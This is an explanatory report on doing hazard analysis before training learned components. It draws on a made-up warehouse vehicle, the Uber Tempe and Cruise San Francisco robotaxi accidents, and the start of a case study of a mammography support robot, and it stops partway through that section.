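# Hazard analysis before model training: defining the safety problem for systems with learned components

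## Hazards, requirements and learned components

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for a system's hazards and the ways they can arise. A hazard is a state in which the system could injure someone or cause some other unacceptable outcome. Engineers have used hazard analysis for decades on aircraft, chemical plants, railways and medical devices. Many such systems now contain learned components, such as a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images or a program that proposes drug doses. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the software and hardware that run it. A system with at least one learned component is a learning-enabled system.

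Safety engineers hold that hazard analysis of the whole system should come before training the learned component, because the hazards determine what the component must get right, under which conditions and how reliably, and what else must be in place for when it is wrong. Many development teams instead train a model, measure its performance, and then consider what could go wrong.

### Losses, hazards and boundaries

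A driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse in which people also walk. Its camera feeds a neural network that labels what lies ahead as person, pallet, shelf or empty floor, and a conventional program turns those labels into steering and braking. The vehicle must not hit people. (The vehicle is imaginary, and so are all its figures below.)

A loss is an outcome that the stakeholders will not accept. An injured worker is the obvious example here, but the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, also includes the loss of anything else a stakeholder values, such as property, a mission or customers' goodwill. The warehouse's owner would probably add crushed stock and stalled deliveries. Stalled deliveries belong on the list because customers would not buy a vehicle that avoided collisions by never moving.

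A hazard is a system state that, together with unfavourable conditions around the system, leads to a loss. For the vehicle, the hazard is that it is moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance. The person may still jump aside, so the hazard does not always lead to a loss.

Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because of what they can control. The system boundary encloses the parts over which the designers have some control, and hazards are states of what lies inside it. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, the wind and the nearness of a town affect whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone, but the engineers can act only on the release. Designers choose where to set the boundary. If it encloses only the vehicle, safety depends entirely on the camera and the brakes, whereas including the aisles makes a fence a possible remedy.

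People new to the method tend to list causes instead of hazards. "The network misses a person" and "the brakes fail" are both causes. Leveson and Thomas warn that starting the list with component faults narrows the search, so that less obvious causes are missed. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, since the description should specify what unsafe means. Listing causes is especially tempting with a learned component, because the machine-learning team already counts misclassifications.

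The operating domain is the set of conditions the designers intend the system to work in. For the vehicle, it might be level, dry concrete, indoor lighting above a stated brightness, speeds up to 2 metres per second, and trained staff with no visitors. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts warehouse movers, which have reasonably predictable surroundings, with self-driving cars. This is therefore an easy case, but conditions will still eventually fall outside the domain, for example when someone leaves the loading door open at dusk in the rain.

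A system safety requirement restates a hazard as something the whole system must do or avoid. For example, a vehicle must stop before it reaches any person in its path. The requirement doesn't mention cameras or networks, because engineers who name a solution this early stop looking for better ones. It also needs a numerical limit on risk, since no system is perfectly safe. The National Academies define risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates. Setting that level requires discussion among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and the level depends on context. Military and commercial aircraft of the same type, for instance, have different tolerable risks.

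A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results, analyses or expert judgement. *Safety* (2024), a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on software with learned models, reports the criticism that evaluators may accept the evidence presented without asking whether the analysis has missed a hazard.

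### Why the model alone is neither safe nor unsafe

If the network labels a crouching worker as a pallet while the vehicle is travelling at full speed with no other sensor, the vehicle may kill him. If the vehicle also has a laser scanner that cuts the motor whenever anything stands in the way, the same error delays the vehicle by a few seconds. A fence that keeps people out of the aisle prevents the error, because no worker is there to be mislabelled.

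*Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, describes a driverless train whose vision model sometimes fails to detect a passenger in the doorway. A pressure sensor in the door prevents the injury without changing the model's error rate, so the error rate alone does not measure the danger. The chapter on *Safety* goes further, claiming that a learned model by itself cannot be unsafe, because harm requires some contact with the world, through a motor or a person who acts on the output.

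Reliability is how consistently a part meets its specification, and a more reliable part does not always make a system safer. The same chapter uses an example from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve may be safer.

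Accidents also happen when every part works. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, sensors in them produced false signals. Engineers knew such sensors would do this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that most software-related losses occur because the program does exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is dangerous. If she is right, testing a component against its own requirements will miss most of the faults that lead to these losses, because the faults are in the requirements.

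### From a loss to a data requirement

Several steps lead from the goal that "nobody gets hurt" to a set of training images, and somebody makes a decision at each step. The table gives one possible chain of steps for the warehouse vehicle.

| Link | Warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|
| Loss | Injury or death of a worker |
| Hazard | The vehicle moves towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance |
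| System safety requirement | The vehicle stops before it reaches a person in its path, in all but one in a million encounters |
| Allocated requirement (camera perception) | Perception reports a person in the path at 4 metres or more, in all but one in a thousand encounters |
| ML safety requirement | As the distance shrinks from 6 to 4 metres, the network misses the person in at most one approach in a thousand, for each listed posture and lighting condition |
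| Data requirement | Images from the vehicle's own camera height, with standing, crouching and half-hidden people in every listed lighting condition, and labels that mark the nearest edge of the body |

The stakeholders choose the losses, and the analysts choose the hazards when they draw the system boundary. Setting the system safety requirement means committing to a level of risk. Suppose the vehicles meet a person in their path 100,000 times a year and everyone concerned accepts one collision in ten years. The requirement then allows one failure per million encounters. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method for building safety cases for learned components, lists sources for such criteria: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the judgement of people who know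 the setting.

Allocation divides the safety requirements among the system's components, and it is mostly a decision about architecture. The 4 metres is based on the distance the vehicle needs to stop. With half a second between image and braking, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 1 metre before it begins to slow. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. Adding a 1-metre margin gives 4 metres.

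The camera can be allowed to miss one person in a thousand because there is a second sensor. If a laser scanner with its own stop circuit also misses one in a thousand, and the two fail independently, both will miss the same person one time in a million. But they may not fail independently. A man lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam and unlike anything in the camera's training images, in which case both sensors miss him.

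Human oversight can also reduce what is required of the component, but Hawkins and colleagues add that the allocation has to account for people's tendency to trust automation too much. They want the allocated requirement to leave out any machine-learning technology or metric. It describes what the system needs from the component, so the team can still decide at this point not to use machine learning.

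The ML safety requirement restates the allocated requirement in quantities that engineers can measure on a model. They cannot measure risk this way, and accuracy is a poor substitute because errors differ in their consequences. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is a danger, while one that misreads it as 30 mph is a nuisance. Much can be lost when the requirement is restated. Telling a human driver to "watch out for pedestrians" implies a great deal that nobody has written down, and the model's developers have to make it explicit.

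Data requirements come last, and Hawkins and colleagues sort them under four properties. Relevance means that the data match the place of use, so footage from a ceiling camera is unsuitable for a vehicle whose camera is at knee height. Completeness means that the data cover the operating domain, and accuracy means that the labels are correct. Balance concerns the proportions of different kinds of cases in the data. For example, 93.6% of the data used to train DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure came from male patients, although doctors would use the model on women as well. A balance requirement could have revealed this before training.

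Hawkins and colleagues say that safety assessment is "not a mere top-down process", because engineers also analyse the model's outputs and feed any new failure modes they find back into the hazard analysis. But they take the system safety requirements as an input to their method and assume that someone has derived them correctly. If the warehouse team never thought of people lying on the floor, the vehicle could still run someone over even if every later step was done correctly.

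### What training changes

Programmers write ordinary software to a written specification, and reviewers can check the code against it. A learned component has no such document. Its specification, as the National Academies put it, is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Training fills the gaps with whatever patterns fit the examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, a rule that no developer would have written and that a code review would not have revealed.

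Errors are also normal in operation. A vision component makes mistakes because the camera cannot capture everything, such as a person behind a rack, and because statistical learning is never exact. These mistakes can be systematic. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the hypothetical example of a train's obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate on average but never detects wheelchair users. A trained model usually repeats the same error on the same input, and separate models trained on the same data tend to share their errors, so a second copy adds little protection.

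For the warehouse, the difference is large. The vehicle takes one second to travel from 6 metres to 4, so a camera that takes ten images per second gives the network ten chances to find the person. If the misses were independent, a network that failed on half of all images would miss the person in only about one approach in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power). But ten consecutive images of a crouching man are nearly identical, so a network that misses him in the first will probably miss him in the tenth.

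Training normally minimises the average error over the whole data set, so a model can lower its error by doing slightly better on common cases at the expense of rare ones. If 50 out of 100,000 test images of people show someone crouching, a network that misses all 50 and detects everyone else scores 99.95%.

The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. As part of the remedy, they describe scenario-driven development, in which engineers divide the operating domain into situations and set a separate error target for each. Engineers must therefore know which situations to single out. A crouching worker matters because he is hard to recognise and slow to get out of the way, which a hazard analysis can reveal before any training images exist. Rarity alone is not enough, since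 people in green hats are also rare and a vehicle's designers have no reason to care about them.

### Four families of hazard analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list every component and the ways it can fail, then trace how each failure would affect the system. For the warehouse network, missing a person leads to a collision, and reporting a person who is not there leads to a blocked aisle.

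Guide-word analysis, best known in the form of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), also works forward, using a fixed list of prompts such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *late* and *instead of*. Analysts combine each prompt with each function or output, drop the combinations that make no sense, and ask what the others would cause. For example, combining *late* with the output "person" leads them to consider what happens if a braking vehicle detects a person late.

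A fault tree works backwards from one bad system-level event, such as a collision with a worker, to the events that could cause it. It joins these events with "and" where several must occur together and with "or" where one is enough. The finished tree makes it easy to spot a single error that can cause the accident on its own.

Control-based analysis treats safety as keeping the system's behaviour within limits. In its main form, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts model the system, including the humans in it, as loops of commands and feedback. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard because of when or how a controller gives or withholds them. They then look for reasons a controller might do so.

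Leveson and Thomas argue that the three older families rest on assumptions that no longer hold: that accidents are chains of failures or deviations, and that parts behave the same alone as they do together. They have cases like the Mars lander in mind. Because they advocate STPA, their criticism of competing techniques needs outside confirmation. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends the older techniques for systems with learned models, while acknowledging that no technique guarantees a complete list of hazards.

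### Before training or after it

Engineers of safety-critical systems usually follow a process called functional safety assessment, which the National Academies set out in eight steps:

1. Hazard analysis: identify the hazards, their causes and their consequences.
2. Risk assessment: judge how likely and how serious they are.
3. Mitigation development: find a remedy for every risk.
4. Safety requirements specification: state what the system, its hardware and its software must do, and how to test each safety measure.
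5. Design and development: build the system to those requirements.
6. Verification and validation: check that the system meets its specification, and that the specification was the right one.
7. Maintenance and monitoring: watch the system in use for faults and decline.
8. Certification and documentation: assemble the evidence for regulators and record every change.

In this scheme, training belongs to the fifth step, after four steps of safety work. The claim under examination is that this work should come before training.

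The traditional argument for this order is that errors found late are far more expensive to fix than those found during requirements analysis. Leveson adds that once a complex design is finished, almost everyone involved has a strong incentive not to accept that its requirements were wrong, and this pressure turns assurance into an exercise in showing that the system is safe. She cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed at Kandahar in 2006. The accident report found that the assurance work had concentrated on demonstrating safety when it should have looked for dangerous design features. Leveson has argued for early analysis throughout her career, and her case rests on experience and accidents rather than on measurements of how much early analysis helps.

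Building the model before defining the product is common. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Thirteen of the organisations build the model first and fit a product around it, thirteen start from the product, and two do both in parallel. In the model-first group, the model's capabilities shape the product's requirements. One such team of eight, which was building a health product for a government client, heard from its users only when something went wrong. The interviews were about cooperation between data scientists and software engineers, so the counts show how common each approach is but not which one yields safer products.

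Model-first teams have a good reason to train before setting requirements, since nobody can say in advance how accurate a network will be, and a requirement that no network can meet is of little use. The National Academies accept much of this reasoning. They say the requirements phase itself typically involves some exploratory data collection and training, because engineers need to see how accuracy grows with the amount of data before they can set a target. The target is then a compromise between the cost of data, the remaining error rate, and the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the system.

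The defensible rule is that hazard analysis should set the requirements before the team trains the model that will go into the system, with experiments allowed beforehand and corrections afterwards. A ban on all training before the analysis is finished would be hard to defend, and the serious sources do not ask for one. A team that assesses risk on a finished model can still reject it, restrict where it runs or add a safeguard. But by then the team has paid for the images and chosen the camera, and has most likely forgotten that a fence was an option. The order of work would hardly matter if late analysis turned out to find the same hazards and teams could remove them just as cheaply.

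## Two robotaxi accidents: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Uber and Cruise each learned that their requirements were wrong only after an accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Investigators reported no broken part in either car, but they published enough recorded data to show how each system labelled the woman and how it responded.

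### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

The Tempe car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. An employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. Just before 10 p.m., the car was travelling along a lit road at about 45 mph, the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

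The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The table follows the reconstruction in the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. After the first radar detection, all the labels came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

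| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
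| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around no longer works and the system holds back its braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |

The car's system detected the woman early and tracked an object at her position from then on, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

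### Three design decisions

Uber's system predicted an object's path using its tracking history, meaning the positions the sensors had already recorded, and a goal that depended on the object's label. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still project a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe. The NTSB's full accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains the wrong labels in two ways. One passage attributes them to a design that did not account for jaywalking, while another treats the labelling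 as a separate difficulty that any automated driving system would face.

Uber's engineers had also designed the system to discard an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the sensors had been following the woman for 1.4 seconds, but the new label "vehicle" erased that history, so the system could not calculate her direction. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal still made the prediction wrong, because vehicles and bicycles in the left lane usually travel along it and she was walking across it.

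The third decision concerned braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the detection and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her that it had begun. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, and it did not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

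Under those limits, the car had to start braking about 42 metres ahead to stop in time, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at 45 mph. This is the author's own calculation from the NTSB's figures. At 45 mph the car moves at 20.1 m/s. Braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to the maximum, during which the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 20.1 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.9 metres. It then needs another 15.2²/(2 × 7) = 16.5 metres to stop from the remaining 15.2 m/s.

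At 2.1 seconds before impact, the system classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. It detected the coming collision 0.9 seconds later, with about 22 metres left. The system's braking limits no longer allowed it to stop in time, although the car itself could brake considerably harder. Police tests on that stretch of road measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate, the car would have needed roughly 21 metres to stop from its speed at the time if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her if she had been standing still, but at a much lower speed.

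A situation counted as an emergency only if the permitted braking could not prevent the collision. After the one-second wait, a car at 45 mph would be about 20 metres closer, and the permitted braking would fall even further short unless the other party had moved, the car had found a way round, or the alarm was false. The wait therefore guaranteed that the system would not brake hard for a person who was in the way and stayed there.

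Uber added the pause because a system under development raises false alarms, and a car that brakes violently for nothing can itself cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the count doesn't show how many of these followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable. It criticized Uber for combining the suppression with a design that did not brake when braking could only soften a crash, and for then leaving the emergency to a person.

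### The operator as the safeguard

In the terms of the warehouse example, Uber had allocated a requirement to the human operator, who had to notice any emergency the software could not handle and brake in time. An attentive operator could probably have met that requirement that night. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from where it hit the woman, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and start to respond.

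The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help even an alert person.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in people's attention when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. Research in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial plants has found the same effect, and it grows as the machine gets better. An engineer who relies on a human monitor therefore has to treat lapses of attention as an expected failure and state what will catch them.

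Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars but removed a second person who might have noticed the operator's lapses in attention. Uber had cameras pointing at the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Staff who checked them between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber therefore had evidence before the accident that its operators were an unreliable safeguard.

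Uber also deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever its own system was driving. It did this because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not prioritize between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated the accident with 20 variations of the woman's movement. With automatic braking starting 1.4 seconds before impact, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In some of the 17, the car avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo has an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably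 before hitting it.

The NTSB found that the company that made these choices had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, but no background in safety. The NTSB listed inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, poor oversight of the operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

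In letters sent that December, the NTSB (2019) made recommendations to regulators as well as to Uber. It asked the federal road-safety regulator to require a safety self-assessment from developers before they tested on public roads, and to evaluate each submission. These assessments were voluntary at the time, and 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB asked Arizona to require each developer to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. A year earlier, the NTSB had told the US Department of Transportation that it wanted an approach that "defines system safety before on-road pilot testing".

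### What a better model would have fixed in Tempe

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash. By then its system could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point, and it kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. Uber had also removed the one-second suppression of braking, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the arithmetic used above, the higher jerk limit alone shortens the stopping distance from 45 mph to about 32 metres. Uber had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

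Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman correctly when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The test shows that the recorded data contained enough information to prevent the death, although the only account of the result is Uber's own. Because the new version included all of the software changes above and others, the test can't isolate which change mattered.

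A more accurate model might well have saved her without any of the other changes. If the classifier had labelled her a pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact and kept that label, the old software could have projected her path from her speed. But the software needed the label to be both correct and stable, and some objects will always be hard to label. A woman walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. A team that started from the hazard, that the car is closing on something moving into its path, could have required the software to track position and direction whatever the label, and would not have discarded the object's tracking history.

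The rest could not have come from training. People decided whether the car would brake for a crash it could only make less severe, whether an alarm would sound at the start of the one-second wait, and whether the operator needed a colleague. A more accurate classifier would have made those decisions matter less often but would not have changed them.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh. It is unknown whether the same settings would have been tolerable at 45 mph.

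### San Francisco: pulling over with a person under the car

Most of the evidence on Cruise comes from the company itself. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers examined what Cruise had told its regulators, and the safety of its cars was outside their scope. A technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, accompanied the report. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes that analysis as heavily redacted and Exponent as known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents into a single timeline. Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably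 as possible.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her own signal, and crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The car was doing about 5.5 mph when she entered the crosswalk. It accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane because its learned predictor correctly calculated that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

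The Nissan hit the woman at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. For almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise system's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The system did not use this information because it did not consider collisions between other road users. It lost track of her within a second of the Nissan's impact, apart from intermittent detections.

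The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment, even allowing for the brakes' delay. The system sent its braking command about half a second later, after detecting an unidentified object in the road, and the car struck her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

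About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. One wheel spun against her body, and the system detected that the car was not moving as it should and stopped it. Otherwise the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over was the car's standard way of reaching what road-vehicle engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. This makes sense after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another. Cruise also had reason to want its cars out of the way, since they had repeatedly stalled in the streets, blocked traffic and obstructed fire crews, and the city had complained loudly. Koopman speculates that this pressure may have influenced the design.

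If a person is under the car, the same manoeuvre causes the injury it is meant to prevent, so the command to move off is an unsafe control action. An engineer could not tell this from the name "minimal risk condition". California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the accident and accused the company of failing to disclose a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

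### The missing requirement on perception

Exponent found three errors that led the car to drive on, according to the insurance news outlet Carrier Management (2024). The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the frontal collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over.

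All three are errors of perception or localisation. Better training could not have made up for the lidar's poor view at that range, because the car's own body blocked much of the space close to the bumper. The wide-angle camera on the left side did show the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. A model trained on images of people lying half under a car might have done better, but someone would first have had to decide that such images were needed.

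Koopman states the requirement that should have governed the decision: before the car moves at all, the position of every vulnerable road user must be unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath. Carried through the chain from the warehouse example, it might read as follows (the wording is illustrative and is not Cruise's or Koopman's):

- **Hazard:** the car moves while a person is under it or caught against it.
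- **System safety requirement:** after touching anything that may be a person, the car stays still until somebody or something has established where that person is.
- **Allocated requirement for perception:** for the space under and against the car, report "person", "clear" or "cannot tell".

The answer "cannot tell" matters most because it lets the car stay stopped when its sensors fail. It also shows the designers how much they require of the learned component. If nothing on the car can ever justify the answer "clear", they must either add a sensor that covers the area under the car or have a person decide.

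Cruise already employed people who could have answered the question. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car by video and sound within five seconds of the collision. By their own account, they could tell that a pedestrian had gone onto the bonnet and that the car "was already pulling over". Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, they were paying attention, but the car did not wait for them. Waiting would have taken a few seconds for the connection, plus however long the assistant needed to decide.

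Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early, since a driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. He is probably right about the dragging, because even an inattentive driver is likely to notice running over a person. After Tempe, it is more doubtful that a driver would have prevented the first impact, which required watching the next lane at the right moment.

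In San Francisco, a better model could have kept track of the woman after the Nissan hit her and recognised her when she landed in front of the robotaxi. Stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes a steady deceleration of about 5.2 m/s² (this report's calculation, ignoring delays), which a car on a dry road can manage. On those figures, quicker and steadier perception would have prevented everything that followed.

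The existing predictor was right about where the pedestrian would be, so a better one would not have made the car slow down for her in the crosswalk. California law requires drivers to reduce speed when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but nobody had made that a requirement for the car. Better prediction of the two paths would not have helped either, because the software had no instruction to treat a collision in the next lane as a danger to the car. If perception still fails, only a rule about what to do when a person's location is unknown keeps the car from moving.

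Exponent identified no failure of hardware or software. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies, which are limits of the intended function that cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. A separate road-vehicle standard covers these insufficiencies.

### Was either hazard foreseeable?

Accidents look more predictable in hindsight. An analyst who has read the San Francisco timeline can easily list "person under the car" as a hazard, but the engineers who designed the pull-over had thousands of other situations to consider. In Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise employees made this objection, calling it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact and describing the scenario as an "insane hypothetical".

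The objection is weak in the Tempe case. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing, and Uber's training course included motorised dummies that simulated them. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The central reservation had brick paths that looked as if they were meant for walking, and four signs telling people not to cross there, which suggests the city knew that people did. A count after the accident found 66 pedestrians in a day along about 500 feet of the road, although a concert nearby probably raised the number. In Uber's favour, there had been no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch in ten years. This is evidence that a collision was unlikely on any single trip, but not that people did not cross there.

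Uber had foreseen the hazard, since it trained its operators to deal with it, but that knowledge stayed in the training department and was not used in the software's path prediction. Listing the hazard would not have helped unless someone also wrote down who or what controls it and how often that control may fail, and then compared the answer with what the cameras in the cars were showing.

The San Francisco accident was harder to anticipate. Few people would have predicted that a hit-and-run driver would throw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car. But the analyst doesn't need to predict the exact sequence, because many sequences lead to the same hazard. A cyclist who falls, a child who runs out from between parked cars or a drunk man lying in the road can all end up under a vehicle. The analyst only needs to ask what happens if the car moves off after a collision while someone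 is underneath, and ordinary drivers know the answer. Analysts who use guide-word methods ask this kind of question about every function. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

It is less certain that an analyst would have given the hazard enough weight. Leaving a car in a traffic lane is also dangerous, and before October 2023 Cruise had heard months of complaints about blocked fire engines but none about a pull-over. A team could have listed both hazards and, in good faith, ranked the stranded car higher. Even so, that team would have seen that the two hazards called for different responses, and that waiting briefly for the remote assistant would address the danger of pulling over without adding much to the danger of blocking the lane.

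There is no public record of whether Cruise's engineers ever made such a comparison. The lawyers' review did not cover safety processes, and much of the technical analysis is blacked out, so an outsider cannot tell whether the engineers missed the hazard of a trapped person or considered it and judged it too unlikely to design for.

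## A robot that assists in mammography: control-based hazard analysis

Unlike Cruise, a British team has published most of its hazard analysis. The team's robot was still a laboratory prototype when the analysis appeared in April 2026.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and the patient has to hold an awkward position while the machine takes it. Many women with little upper-body strength cannot do this, and staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation. York Hospital had to turn away a woman paralysed from the chest down. Months later she learned she had stage three breast cancer, according to York Press' *Funding win for York scientist's two-armed carer robot project*. A radiologist at the hospital asked a roboticist at the University of York for help, which led to MammoBot, a pair of robot arms that support the patient from under her arms.

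Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe how the robot works in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Its software reconstructs the patient's posture using thermal sensors, which the team chose over ordinary cameras to protect her privacy. Force sensors in the robot's wrists measure how hard the arms are pressing and send the readings to the software. A radiographer supervises, makes small adjustments by remote control and triggers the X-ray. A carer may help the patient into place beforehand. The team tested the arms on a 50 kg mannequin and on one of its own members, in front of a mock X-ray machine.

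Stefanakos and colleagues call the robot "embodied AI" but do not identify any part of it as learned. The posture software is the part most likely to be learned, since their tables mention misclassification and confidence thresholds, but posture software can also be built without learning.

### The theory behind the method

The team used two techniques, one of which was STPA, the main form of control-based analysis. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident theory that Leveson set out in *Engineering a Safer World*. In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system did not keep its behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible cause of that.

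In this theory, a controller is any person, program or organisation that issues commands to reach a goal. It has rules for choosing commands (the control algorithm) and a picture of the current situation (the process model), which feedback keeps up to date. If the picture is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when it is in perfect working order.

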